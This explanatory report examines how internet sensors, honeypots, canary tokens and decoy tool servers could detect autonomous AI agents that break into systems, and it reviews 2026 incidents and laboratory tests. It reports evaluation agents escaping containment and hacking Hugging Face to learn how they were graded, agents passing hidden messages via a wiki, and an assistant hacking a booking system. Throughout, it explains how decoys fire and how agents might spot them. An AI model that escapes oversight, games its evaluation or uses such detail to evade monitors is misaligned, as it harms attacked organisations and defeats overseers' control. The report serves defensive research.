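# Early warning sensors for autonomous AI agents on the internet

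## What would an early warning network for AI agents watch for?

An early warning network for AI agents would use sensors spread across the internet to detect AI systems that break into computers or act outside their permitted limits, and its operators would report how often that happens. Nobody runs such a network yet, but its parts exist separately. Security firms track ordinary hackers with networks of sensors, researchers have built decoys for AI, and volunteers search public records for traces of AI activity. The case for combining these parts rests largely on disclosures by several AI developers in the summer of 2026 that their models had attacked outside organisations.

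An *AI agent* is a language model that pursues a goal by using tools and acting in steps, with little or no human direction. An assistant that opens a gym's website, finds a class full and keeps trying to book a place is an agent, while a chatbot that only recommends the class is not. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI by their ability to act, with direct effects on the systems they connect to. The model itself only produces text. The software around it, called the *harness*, gives the model tools, runs its commands and feeds back the results. In the gym example, the harness loads the page, clicks where the model's output directs and passes the next page back to the model.

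A *sensor* is any point on the internet that records activity and reports it to a collector. For example, a home router is a sensor if it logs connection attempts from strangers and sends the log to its manufacturer. A *honeypot* is a decoy service that records visits. It has no legitimate users, so any visit is suspicious. A *canary token* is a planted item, such as a fake password or link, that raises an alert when somebody uses it. *Telemetry* is the stream of records that sensors send to their collector.

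Decoys, or honeypots, matter because they receive hardly any innocent visits, whereas a busy shop's website receives thousands for every hostile one.

### Three targets

Some agents cause harm because their user wants them to. An attacker directs these *misused agents* like any other hacking tool. *Rogue AI* (Furze, 2026) mentions a government in the Asia-Pacific that lost 2,500 personnel records to a swarm (a group of coordinating agents) built from open-source agents. In September 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, detected an espionage campaign in which it estimates that agents carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical operations on their own.

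A *rogue agent* acts outside what its developer or operator authorised. The best-known case is the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) recounts how, during an evaluation by OpenAI, hundreds of the company's agents got access to the internet and hacked the platform to find out how they were being graded. The stakes can also be tiny. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes Australia's first known autonomous AI hack, which began when a man asked his assistant to book a sold-out fitness class. Furze describes what appears to be the same case, in which another gym-goer lost a place on the waitlist.

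Many people dislike the word "rogue". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls it an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines and hides the real issues. A critic quoted in Fortune (2026) goes further, arguing that Anthropic's agents were "just doing exactly what human beings told them to do." That objection carries weight in assigning blame but less in detection, because the definition depends on permission and not on motive. If a developer tells an agent to attack a practice target and the agent attacks a real company, the company has still suffered an attack that nobody authorised. Schneier's *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (2026) similarly separates people who use AI to hack from AIs that hack on their own, "not even maliciously".

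The third target is an agent that keeps itself running with no operator. *Sovereign Agents: The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control*, a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is about this possibility. Hermes (2026), in *Guilty On Two Counts*, a blog post written by an AI, quotes the report's definition: agents outside human control that "pursue open-ended, evolving survival". Ben Hayum and his two coauthors forecast that such agents will be possible soon, if they are not already. Euronews' *'Sovereign AI agents' could evade every kill switch and threaten national security* (2026) describes the worry as less about rogue agents that stray during a task than about "agents that never stop". Such an agent need not have escaped from anyone. A person could set one up on rented computers, give it a way to earn money, and leave it running.

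All three kinds of agent can look identical from outside. When somebody tries a stolen password on a honeypot, the log shows the attempt and perhaps how it was made, but not who authorised it, or whether anyone did. Finding out which kind of agent was involved takes a second step, usually asking a developer or a hosting company, and the possible responses depend on the answer. An attacker's agent is a matter for the police and for whoever can close the attacker's accounts. A developer can switch off its own stray agent once it learns of it. If an agent has no operator, the only party to contact is the company whose computers it occupies.

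### Breaking in, breaking out, and what had not happened

The three targets differ in who wanted the activity. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) instead classifies activity by what the agent did and deliberately leaves aside why. His four types are breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration.

Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to somebody else's system, through a technical flaw or by trickery. Breaking out means escaping the environment where a developer has confined the agent. The Hugging Face attack involved both. OpenAI was running several models through ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether an AI can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Furze explains that the company had relaxed some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability, and relied on an isolated environment to keep them off the open internet. The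 models escaped that environment and then broke into Hugging Face's systems.

An agent can compromise outside systems without breaking out of its test environment. Simonnet's *The Rise of Rogue AI Agents* counts four organisations that reported agents leaving their evaluations and compromising real outside systems. In one case, the agent escaped through a zero-day, a flaw that the software's makers did not know about. In two others, live internet access had been left open. This difference affects where to put the alarms. A detector on the boundary of the test environment catches an agent that forces its way through, but it may register nothing unusual when an agent leaves by a connection that was already open. In that case, the first abnormal event happens on a stranger's machine.

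A full escape would go further than a breakout, because the model or a working copy of it would be running where its developer could not reach it. In insider infiltration, an agent would abuse a position of trust within an organisation. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) treats this as related to the old problem of disloyal staff, since organisations now give AI tools tasks that people used to perform. It finds almost no exchange between AI specialists and the personnel-security specialists who have studied human insiders for decades.

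On 9 October 2026, Sourbut judged that breaking in and breaking out had already happened, and that the other two types, full escape and infiltration, remained "hypothetical but perhaps nearby". No later account overturns that. On 30 November, Miner (2026), in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, traced the year's "escaped AI" headlines to four causes: an exploited containment flaw, a misconfigured evaluation, misplaced trust between an AI coding tool and its host computer, and a controlled honeypot study. None of these is a full escape or an infiltration. So by early December 2026 two types had been observed and two had not, though the second finding is less certain. A break-in leaves a victim who may notice it, but a model that had copied itself to rented machines and stayed quiet might not, and nobody was systematically searching for such models.

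An outside network is best suited to detecting break-ins, because a break-in always touches a machine that belongs to somebody else, and that machine could be a decoy. A fully escaped model would also have to do some things in public view, such as finding computers to run on. The network is least suited to detecting infiltration, because an agent that abuses access it already has may never touch the open internet. The most likely way to detect that agent is a canary token among the organisation's own files.

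### Why developers' own monitoring is not enough

An outside network has to add something to what developers already catch by testing their models before release and monitoring them afterwards. Anthropic found the 2025 espionage campaign by monitoring its own users. In August 2026, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, OpenAI said it had detected another case of its models hacking companies.

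An early warning network could watch for incidents that developers and government testers miss, even though they monitor AI models closely. Simonnet reports that Anthropic and Meta did not detect their own incidents as they happened. The two companies learned of them later, from a review of 141,000 past test runs and from a testing partner that got in touch. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, also found only on investigation that some of its test agents had engaged in "sustained, potentially harmful activity directed at real people and organizations" (quoted in Fortune). The problem may grow because developers have begun to use other AI systems for this monitoring, which Casper and Mindermann warn makes it harder for a company to understand whether its own oversight works. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026)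 argues that laboratories have since moved quickly to lock down their test environments, but the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace.

Developers may also notice an incident without disclosing it. Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that it had detected an autonomous attack, and OpenAI revealed only days later that its models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #78*). In September the public learned of other episodes, including agents that used an old wiki to pass messages to one another and agents that attacked a software repository. According to the Reuters report to which Kapoor and Narayanan link, the repository attack happened before the one on Hugging Face, yet it became public about two months after that attack did. Some of these delays may be due to ignorance, others to unfinished investigations or a wish to avoid embarrassment. Outsiders cannot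 easily tell which, and in each case other potential targets went without a warning in the meantime.

No developer controls an *open-weight* model, which is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. The company that made it receives no logs, cannot suspend an account and cannot switch it off. Casper and Mindermann estimate that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability. If that lag holds, then sometime between October 2026 and July 2027 open-weight models will be able to do what OpenAI's agents could do in July 2026. For misused agents and agents without an operator, this is the strongest reason to have sensors outside the AI companies, because better monitoring at OpenAI or Anthropic would do nothing about an agent that runs on neither company's model.

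### What the Singapore Consensus asks for

Singapore convened the scientists behind the Consensus in May 2026 and published the result in July. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed in their individual capacities, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Shanghai AI Lab. The 2026 edition makes "societal resilience", or preparing for failures that prevention has not stopped, a fourth main area of research. Its first topic is monitoring the AI ecosystem, which means identifying and tracking AI systems, the data they produce and their effects, wherever they are.

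Casper and Mindermann state the problem bluntly. Agents now interact, write programs and take actions together on the web, "and humans know little about their actions." They list six lines of work:

- giving outside authorities more knowledge of the models that developers use internally
- monitoring cloud services and hardware, to learn who uses computing power and for what
- monitoring users, to find those who misuse a service
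- tracing how people use models over time
- labelling or recognising AI-generated content
- identifying which model is which, including altered copies of open-weight models

The first four depend mainly on records that developers and cloud companies hold. Outsiders can pursue the last two, but these identify texts, images and models, and reveal little about what an agent has done. None of the six is a sensor on the open internet. The Consensus comes closest when it calls for "real world field observations" of many agents at once and recommends monitoring groups of deployed agents so that defenders can detect and shut down coordinated misuse. A network of decoys would fit both requests, though the Consensus does not propose one.

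The paper also acknowledges that thorough awareness of agents in cyberspace is "inherently hard" to maintain, and that hostile actors can get round most of the methods. When discussing the labelling of AI-generated content, it points out that forensic scientists find fingerprints useful even though criminals can avoid leaving them. This analogy only partly applies to warning sensors, because a fingerprint examiner starts from a known crime, whereas a warning network has to discover that something happened. If an agent evades the network, the whole incident may go unnoticed.

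### Alerts, methods and levels

If such a network existed and an agent entered one of its honeypots, the operators could produce three different things from the record of the visit.

They could send an *alert* that something behaving like an AI agent tried to log in, listing the time, the source address and the passwords it tried. An alert is useful to someone who can act on it immediately, such as the company hosting that address or the developer whose model may be involved. It becomes less useful with each hour, and recipients who get a few false alerts will start to ignore the rest.

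They could write a *description of a method*, explaining how the agent searched for passwords, what it did when a command failed, and where it left messages for other agents. This is less urgent but needs more detail. One well-recorded visit may be enough, and other organisations can then search their old logs for the same pattern. If somebody had published a description of agents passing notes on a disused wiki in the spring of 2026, the owners of other disused wikis would have known what to look for.

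Or they could report an overall level of activity, as health authorities report the level of influenza without naming a patient. A level can be useful even when individual flags are too unreliable for alerts. Suppose a fixed set of honeypots flags 40 visits a week as the work of AI agents, and half of those flags are wrong. If the count rises to 120 while the number of wrong flags stays at about 20, the real visits have risen from 20 to about 100. This inference holds only if the number of wrong flags stays steady and the sensors don't change from week to week.

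No such level existed for 2026, and the news was a poor substitute. Furze observes that three of the largest laboratories admitted to break-ins within two weeks, but people found at least some of those incidents by going back through old records, so the cluster partly reflects when they looked. Headline counts can also include stories that aren't incidents. One of the four stories Miner sorted was a controlled study in which nothing escaped.

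## How do internet-wide sensor networks work, and which attackers do they see?

Measuring hostile activity consistently over time requires a fixed set of sensors. Researchers have run such sets since about 2001, mostly to follow computer worms and attacks that flood websites with traffic. The simplest kind is the *network telescope*, a block of internet addresses that no computer uses, so nobody has a legitimate reason to send traffic there. Honeypots also reply to each visitor and record what it tries next. Both are good at detecting attackers who try addresses at random. Whether they would detect AI agents depends on how the agents pick their targets.

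### From a packet to a published report

CAIDA, a research centre at the University of California San Diego, runs one of the largest telescopes, on addresses that belong to an amateur radio organisation. Suppose a hacker's program is looking for computers that accept remote logins. It sends a short packet to one address after another, asking to open a connection. If an address is in CAIDA's block, routers deliver the packet to the telescope. A filter discards packets sent to the parts of the block that real users occupy, using a list that the centre updates twice a day, according to CAIDA's *The UCSD Network Telescope*. The capture machine never replies to the remaining packets but stores them, including the time, the sender's address and the *port*, a number that shows which service the sender wanted (22, for example, for the remote-login system SSH).

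CAIDA's *Historical and Near-Real-Time UCSD Network Telescope Traffic Dataset* reports that the telescope collects more than 3 terabytes of traffic a day before compression. The latest 14 days stay on local disks, and older files go to tape. Software condenses the packets into short records of who contacted what, and analysts sort the records by cause. Some packets come from mistakes, such as a mistyped address, and others from scans. Others are *backscatter*, which is replies from websites under attack. An attacker floods a website with packets that carry forged sender addresses, the website replies to those addresses, and some of the replies reach the telescope. CAIDA publishes a daily list of such attacks, leaving out any that reach fewer than 25 telescope addresses. Researchers who pass its vetting can run their own programs on the recent data but cannot download it with the addresses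 intact. The telescope's data has led to 307 publications.

Because the telescope never replies, it records the request to connect but not what the sender would have done next. The sender's address may also be forged. *Through a Smaller Lens* (Degen, Kempen and colleagues) reports two large bursts of forged traffic aimed at CAIDA's telescope in one week of April 2025. The larger burst had 79 times the usual number of apparent senders, so a raw count from that week would show a false surge in activity.

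### Sensors that reply

A honeypot accepts the connection, which shows that the visitor can receive replies at its stated address and rules out most forgery. The visitor then sends its first real message, such as a password, a web request or an attack on a known flaw. *Cloud Watching* (Izhikevich, Tran and colleagues, 2023) used honeypots run by GreyNoise, a company that places them in commercial clouds. On remote-login ports, these honeypots ran Cowrie, which imitates a login screen and stores the usernames and passwords that visitors try. On other ports, they kept only the first message. The Honeynet Project, a volunteer organisation founded in 1999, develops free honeypot software, so a university or small firm can run honeypots without writing the software itself.

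Recording that first message makes a large difference to a count of attackers. In the *Cloud Watching* data, about a quarter of the traffic to SSH ports made no attempt to log in, and three-quarters of the messages to the standard web port contained no attack. An analyst who had only a telescope's port numbers would have had to guess which visitors were hostile.

Amazon's network, MadPot, does this on a much larger scale. Amazon security engineer Nima Sharifi Mehr conceived it in the late 2010s, and the company described it publicly in 2023. Rama's *AWS Pulls Back the Curtain on 'MadPot,' Its Internal Security Intelligence Tech* reports that MadPot's sensors recorded more than 100 million interactions a day at the time, of which about 500,000 went far enough for Amazon to class them as malicious. MadPot runs any malware it receives in an isolated environment to find out what it does. Amazon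 can then disconnect the attacker's machines if they are in its own cloud, or pass the details to an internet provider or government agency.

SecurityWeek's *AWS Using MadPot Decoy System to Disrupt APTs, Botnets* gives two examples of attacks that revealed details a telescope would not have captured. Sandworm, a Russian state hacking group, tried to exploit a flaw in one brand of network security device on a MadPot decoy, and the details it left behind helped Amazon warn a customer the group was also attacking. Code that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group, sent to a decoy had a distinctive signature that let Amazon connect activities that had looked unrelated.

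*AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) reports that MadPot had tens of thousands of sensors by late 2026 and that one of them had recorded an AI agent breaking in. *AWS warns internet-exposed AI systems are top target* (Sugue, 2026) describes AI software as the fastest-growing target, with quarterly attempts to exploit its known flaws rising from about 680,000 to 6.2 million during the year. The median time before such an attack reached a new sensor fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026, according to *AWS誘捕系統實測 AI Agent不到13分鐘狂飆94項入侵指令* (林, 2026). These figures cover attacks on AI systems, and ordinary scripts could have sent most of them, so the figures don't measure how many AI agents are attacking.

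### Many sites, one collector

One organisation's sensors usually occupy a narrow set of addresses. DShield, a project of the SANS Internet Storm Center, covers a wider range by collecting firewall logs from volunteers. In *Network Telescopes*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2004) class DShield as a distributed telescope, in which small groups of addresses in different places work together as one larger telescope. They note that this design requires synchronising clocks and gathering data across all the sites, and that the networks differ in capacity and delay.

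Sordello, Mellia and colleagues (2026), in *Holoscope*, describe a recent design that automates most of this work. It runs at 10 organisations in Europe, the US and Brazil, with 11,520 addresses available, and works as follows:

1. A host organisation provides a computer and some unused addresses, and a script installs the software remotely.
2. The computer opens an encrypted tunnel to a central server. No sensor has a tunnel to another sensor, so an intruder who takes over one cannot easily reach the next.
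3. The centre sends the computer a telescope module, a honeypot or both. Another module steers each packet to the right one, blocks outgoing traffic from the silent addresses and limits the rate of replies, so that attackers cannot turn the sensor against somebody else.
4. The sensor saves packets to its own disk, and a program copies them to central storage. The host can limit or forbid this copying.
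5. Analysis software runs on the most powerful computer available.

The software adds only about 300 megabytes of memory use to an ordinary sensor, so hosting one takes few resources. Spreading sensors out also makes good use of scarce addresses. Degen and colleagues found that a block of 256 addresses at two smaller telescopes recorded about 28 senders per address in an hour, while a block of 65,536 recorded 1.2, because the same senders appeared repeatedly across the larger block. This makes the loss of address space less damaging. Over a decade, CAIDA's telescope shrank by 34% and that of Merit, a research network in Michigan, by 96%. *Merit Network Telescope* (2025) recommends adding honeypots to capture detail that the telescope's broad view lacks.

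Location affects what a sensor records. In Holoscope, adjacent blocks of addresses in Italy shared about nine in ten of the busiest senders, but an Italian site and a Brazilian one typically shared only four in ten. A site in Brescia received three to four times as much traffic as the others, possibly because its addresses resemble the private ones that home routers use. When the researchers switched on a simple program that replied to visitors, traffic to those addresses peaked at about ten times the usual level for silent ones.

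### How long a random scanner takes to reach a sensor

IPv4, the older internet address system and the one that most scanners search, has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, addresses. Let *p* be the share that the sensors hold. If a scanner picks addresses at random, each probe misses with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* independent probes all miss with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

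P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

and the average number of probes up to the first hit is 1/*p*. Moore and colleagues turn this into a time by dividing by the scanner's speed. A telescope with 1/256 of IPv4 needs 256 probes on average, or about 26 seconds at 10 probes a second, a speed close to that of the Code Red worm of 2001. A thousand single-address sensors need about 4.3 million probes, or five days.

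| Sensors | Average wait at 10 probes a second | Wait for a 95% chance of a hit | Chance that 50 random probes include a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/256 of IPv4 (16.8 million addresses) | 26 seconds | 1.3 minutes | 18% |
| CAIDA's telescope in 2025 (10.9 million) | 39 seconds | 2 minutes | 12% |
| Holoscope (11,520) | 10 hours | 31 hours | 1 in 7,500 |
| 1,000 single addresses | 5 days | 15 days | 1 in 86,000 |
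| One address | 13.6 years | 41 years | 1 in 86 million |

CAIDA's pages still give the size of its telescope as 1/256 of IPv4. The table's figure is lower because it uses the count by Degen and colleagues, which leaves out addresses in legitimate use.

How quickly sensors detect a random scanner depends on how many addresses they cover, not where those addresses are, so a thousand scattered sensors detect it as quickly as a thousand in a row. The scanner's speed matters just as much. At 1,000 probes a second, the five-day wait falls to 72 minutes. One packet may be a typing error, so operators usually want several from the same source before they treat it as a scan. Waiting for three packets takes three times as long, on average, as waiting for one.

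By the same formula, random scanners would together have to send about 460,000 probes a second for a single new address to have an even chance of being hit within MadPot's 107 minutes. That is possible, since modern tools can scan all of IPv4 in minutes. But attackers who tried only Amazon's address ranges, or who looked up new machines in a search engine, would need far fewer probes.

### Attackers who choose their targets

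Richter and Berger (2019), in *Scanning the Scanners*, measured how common such selection is using firewall logs from 89,000 servers of Akamai, a company that delivers web content from machines in more than 1,300 networks. For each scan in November 2018, they tested whether its targets were spread across the address space as if chosen at random. About 32% of the 2.2 million scans failed this test, and a third of those reached at most ten of the address blocks in which Akamai had servers. A conventional telescope received the general background scanning but little of the targeted scanning.

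Each server also had two neighbouring addresses, and looking up a website's name revealed only one of them. About 40,600 scans went mainly to that address, which suggests that the scanners had started from lists of websites. These were only 2% of all scans, but Richter and Berger counted a visitor as a scanner only if it reached at least 100 of their addresses, so an agent with 50 targets would not appear in their figures.

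The share of attackers a telescope sees can depend heavily on which service they target. Izhikevich and colleagues compared 440 cloud honeypots with a telescope of 475,000 unused addresses during a week in July 2021. Of the sources that scanned for SSH on the cloud honeypots, only 13% also sent an SSH probe to the telescope. Among those that tried to break in, only 7.5% did. For Telnet, an older remote-login system, 91% of scanners also probed the telescope, probably because the botnets that look for Telnet do not avoid unused addresses.

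The researchers also tested whether attackers find targets through Censys and Shodan, search engines that list machines on the internet and the services they run. They hid some honeypots from both engines and let only one engine list a single service on each of the others. Web servers listed on Censys received four times as much malicious traffic per hour as hidden ones, and SSH servers listed on Shodan received 2.8 times as much. Addresses that the engines had listed in the past but could no longer inspect received 7.3 times as much malicious web traffic. These multiples are rough because the groups were small, with 8 hidden addresses and 18 newly listed ones.

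Other scanners favour addresses near their own. *Spoki* (2021) examined a European telescope of 256 addresses and found that six of the ten most active source networks lay in the same block of 65,536 addresses as the telescope. *Darknet-Based Inference of Internet Worm Temporal Characteristics* (2010) adjusts the detection formula for this preference. If a share *a* of the probes stays close to the sender, the chance that any given probe reaches a distant telescope falls from *p* to (1 − *a*)*p*. With 70% of probes staying local, the average wait for a telescope with 1/256 of IPv4 rises from 26 seconds to 85. A partial preference therefore delays detection only a little, but an attacker who never probes at random will never reach the telescope.

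Much scanning is still indiscriminate. Degen and colleagues compared one large block from each of three telescopes in April 2025 and found that 37% of sources reached all three within an hour. That percentage leaves out attackers who avoid telescopes, because it covers only sources that reached at least one of the three.

IPv6, the newer address system, has 2¹²⁸ addresses, which is too many for random scanning to work. *Unveiling IPv6 Scanning Dynamics* (2025) explains that an IPv6 telescope has to imitate the signs of a live network to attract any scanners. The scanners that do arrive have usually picked the network from public data.

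### Which agents behave like scanners?

Moore and colleagues point out that when an attacker does not choose targets at random, *p* depends on how it chooses them. For an agent that works from a list, *p* is the share of decoys on that list. Suppose a search engine returns 20,000 databases of a certain type and 200 of them are decoys. An agent that tries 50 of them at random has about a 40% chance of touching at least one decoy. CAIDA's 10.9 million empty addresses would receive nothing, because they appear on no such list. If the agent instead takes 50 server addresses from a code repository and none of them is a decoy, its chance of touching one is zero.

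An agent behaves like a scanner when any vulnerable machine will do. An attacker may want thousands of computers for a botnet, or an agent without an operator may need somewhere to run. The agent could then run an ordinary scanning tool across wide ranges of addresses. A telescope would record the scan, but the packets would look the same as if a person had started the tool. The Shadowserver Foundation's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) covers 15 software packages, already in circulation, that let language models find and exploit weak systems with little human involvement. The foundation, a non-profit that monitors internet security, now scans the internet daily for copies that users have left exposed. These scans can find an agent's software before the agent attacks a sensor, but they miss copies that aren't exposed.

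An agent with a particular goal may have no reason to try random addresses. OpenAI's agents had none when they attacked Hugging Face for information about their own evaluation, and neither did the Australian assistant, which needed a place in one gym's class. The same goes for an agent that an attacker sends after chosen companies. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) describes an autonomous agent that sought Amazon cloud credentials at Perplexity, an AI search company, and related attacks that obtained credentials at two other firms. If the attacker picked those companies by name, a telescope would have recorded nothing.

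Telescopes are therefore best suited to detecting misused agents in mass break-in campaigns, and would probably have missed the best-known rogue agents of 2026. To detect an agent with a narrow goal, a sensor has to be somewhere the task might lead the agent, such as a search result, a link on a page or a password in a shared file.

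## Which decoys and canary tokens would an AI agent touch?

An AI agent is likely to touch a decoy only if the decoy is on its path to something it needs. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) had a small language model try to export protected records from a mock online service. The service contained decoys, including a backup file with a fake key, but it also leaked a real key on a debugging page. The model read the real key and exported the records in six requests without opening any decoy. Ghifiardi then replaced the real key on that page with a fake one, and another small model used the fake key in 19 of 20 sessions.

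Both models were far smaller than the leading models of 2026, and the instructions in the later test told the agent where to look. The 19 sessions therefore show that an agent will use a key it finds on its route, but not how many agents would have found the page without being told. The earlier test suggests that agents may miss decoys scattered at random, because an agent with a working route has no reason to explore.

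### Six needs and a decoy for each

To place decoys on an agent's route, a defender has to guess what the agent will look for.

| What the agent needs | Possible decoy | Who else might touch it |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | A fake cloud key in a settings file or code repository | Thieves, and researchers who search for leaked keys |
| Tools | A fake tool server in an agent's settings | Human intruders, and the owner's own agent |
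| Computing power | A poorly protected server with AI chips | Cryptocurrency miners and botnets |
| Free model access | A server that seems to run a language model for anybody | People who want AI without paying |
| Data | Fake customer records, model files or test answers | Thieves, spies and competitors |
| A place to store notes | An abandoned wiki that accepts anonymous edits | Spammers |

By late 2026, agents had already looked for several of these. The agent that attacked Perplexity was looking for Amazon cloud credentials. At Hugging Face, agents tried to find secrets in the system that builds and tests software, according to Tracebit. Tracebit sells decoys for cloud systems and argues that its fake keys could have raised an alarm there. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that agents in the same incident asked one another for help on an improvised message board.

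An agent with no operator cannot act without a model to run on. *OllamaDrama* (2026) presents a decoy that imitates Ollama, a program for running open-weight models. It also describes HIVE-AI, a decoy that imitates five AI services, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

### How a canary token fires

A fake key for AWS, Amazon's cloud, works like this:

1. A defender asks a token service for a key and gives it an email address for alerts. The security company Thinkst runs a free service of this kind, called Canarytokens.
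2. The service supplies a key that AWS recognises but that opens nothing.
3. The defender puts the key where an intruder would look, such as a settings file, and uses a different key in each place.
4. An agent reads the file and tries the key, perhaps by asking AWS which account it belongs to.
5. AWS logs the request. The token service checks the log, finds the key and emails the defender the time and the address that the request came from.

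Each key sits in only one place, so the alert also shows which file the visitor read. This kind of token goes off only when someone tries the key, so an agent that copies the key without trying it goes unnoticed. Tracebit avoids this gap by storing fake secrets in AWS's vault for passwords and keys and raising an alert whenever somebody reads one.

Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) consider fake credentials harder to recognise than most decoys, because an attacker cannot test one without using it. But Tracebit warns that AI can quickly check large amounts of data for other signs of a decoy, such as a key that nobody has used for six months.

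### How a decoy tool server records a visitor

Many agents connect to outside tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. The agent's settings file lists its MCP servers, so an intruder who reads the file learns what else is within reach. Security specialist Zeltser, in *Build a Decoy MCP Server to Catch AI Agent Attackers*, adds a false entry called "vault" to that list. The entry points to a small program on a rented web service, which raises an alert at three stages:

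1. **Connection.** The visitor's software introduces itself. The decoy records its address and the name it gives, then replies with a server name and a version number.
2. **Listing.** The visitor asks which tools the server offers. The decoy lists two, one for reading secrets and one for searching the company's main database.
3. **Use.** The visitor calls a tool, and the decoy records which one and what the visitor asked for, such as all users with "admin" in their email address.

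The secret-reading tool returns a fake AWS key. The key can be a canary token, which triggers a second alert if the visitor tries it elsewhere. The database tool refuses access and returns a message that it has logged the incident. Zeltser treats listing the tools as a sign that somebody is looking around, and using one as a sign of intent.

The owner's own agent reads the same settings file, so it will connect to the decoy in every session unless the owner disables that entry. After that, a connection strongly suggests an intruder, though the intruder could be a person. Zeltser also mentions a public version by Harshad Sadashiv Kadam that any MCP client can find. A public server suits an internet-wide network better because it does not depend on a break-in at a particular machine. But a curious developer, or an agent looking for useful tools for someone, may connect in good faith.

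### Bait that only a rogue agent would want

The decoys described so far attract intruders of every kind. A contributor to an online AI safety forum has proposed narrower decoys, which would offer goods or services valuable to a rogue agent just starting out but nearly useless to people or businesses. One example is a data centre that rents out computers without asking customers who they are.

Under this proposal, the decoys would range from crude to well hidden. Visits to only the crude ones would suggest that rogue agents were still unsophisticated, while visits to the hidden ones would suggest that more capable agents had appeared. The contributor wants the decoys in place early, while such agents are rare, to measure the normal level of visits. If a company then released an open-weight model and visits rose a week later, the increase would be a warning.

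Other forum members objected that public discussion of honeypots could end up in the training data of the models they are meant to catch. The contributor accepted this but replied that the decoys are for early agents, which would waste effort if they became too cautious. According to the proposal itself, a superintelligent AI would probably recognise the traps.

A more basic difficulty is that criminals want most of the same things. Spammers and people who host malware also look for computers that nobody will trace to them. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest similar bait for agents that sustain themselves, including computing power, model files, cryptocurrency wallets and banking services that normally check a customer's identity. A money launderer would want those banking services too. Mittelsteadt and colleagues also describe distinguishing an agent outside human control from a highly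 autonomous agent that humans still control as an unsolved problem.

Some decoys come closer to the ideal because their value depends on the agent's situation. A fake set of grading rules for one internal test would be valuable to an agent taking that test, but few thieves would want it. OpenAI's agents sought this kind of information at Hugging Face. A message board is useful to anybody, but the test's developer could give the address of a decoy board only to the agents. Any visitor would then probably be one of those agents or a member of staff.

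This method requires the defender to know where the agent starts, which a developer does and an outside network usually doesn't. For an agent that somebody set up on rented computers months ago, the network would have to use bait that criminals also want. A visit would then be only a reason to investigate.

### What agents did in laboratory tests

Most tests of whether agents touch decoys have given the agents a goal in an artificial system. In June, Tracebit (2026) ran ten leading models 951 times against a test account on AWS. In 95.9% of the runs in which an agent gained administrator control, it set off a canary before its first critical action. The median warning came eight minutes before that action.

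A month later, Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) reported 152 runs with five models in an account with about 300 resources. In half of the comparison, the account contained one fake secret. Its text mentioned a subject, such as dangerous biology, that leads a safety-trained model or its provider to stop the session. The share of runs that completed at least one attack fell from 91% without the secret to 15% with it, and every attack that succeeded with the secret present also raised an alert. However, the agents were told to explore the whole account, which made them more likely to read a planted secret than an agent looking for one particular file. The text could also stop the account owner's agents.

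In October, Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) compared ordinary canaries with nine further deceptions, separately and together, in 773 runs with seven models. The deceptions included encrypted files that took considerable effort to crack and a fake security report that labelled real targets as canaries. The table shows the results with all nine in place.

| Measure | Ordinary canaries only | With all nine deceptions |
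|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached at least one objective | 70 of 71 | 13 of 70 |
| Runs that reached one within five minutes | 41 of 71 | 0 of 70 |
| Average objectives per run | 2.48 | 0.23 |
| Model cost per objective (six models) | $1.33 | $31.10 |
| Average length of a run by the Astra model | 9 minutes | 81 minutes |

These figures come from one artificial account, with about ten runs for each model in each condition and a two-hour limit. Tracebit excluded runs in which a model refused or its provider blocked it. The company also has a large stake in the answer, because it has said that AI attackers are an "existential threat" to its business. It found more capable models harder to deceive. Astra still reached an objective in 8 of its 10 runs with every deception in place.

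Both versions of the account contained ordinary canaries, so the October results don't show how often agents touch them. They do show that decoys can keep an agent busy, and a longer visit gives a sensor more to record. But some deceptions that protect a system would be useless in a sensor, because the warning network would lose the visit it was set up to record. Used alone, the fake security report cut successful runs from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40 for four of the models, partly because some agents believed it and stopped early. In the June benchmark, just telling agents that deception might be present reduced full compromises from 20% to 3%.

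### Tokens that a person and a model read differently

An ordinary canary token fires the same way for a person and for an agent. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) describes tokens that could distinguish the two, using characters that appear one way on a screen and another way to a language model. For example, a web address can end in invisible characters. A person who reads and types the address leaves them out, while a model that reproduces them requests a longer address, so the server can tell the two apart.

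To test the idea, the researchers hid between 1 and 20 such characters in a password from a hacking exercise. A person copied the password from a text editor, four models each reproduced it, and they counted a detection when a model's version differed from the person's. Some characters worked consistently on all four models. The test depends on the model writing out the password itself. If an agent has a program read the file and pass the password to the login screen, the characters may arrive unchanged.

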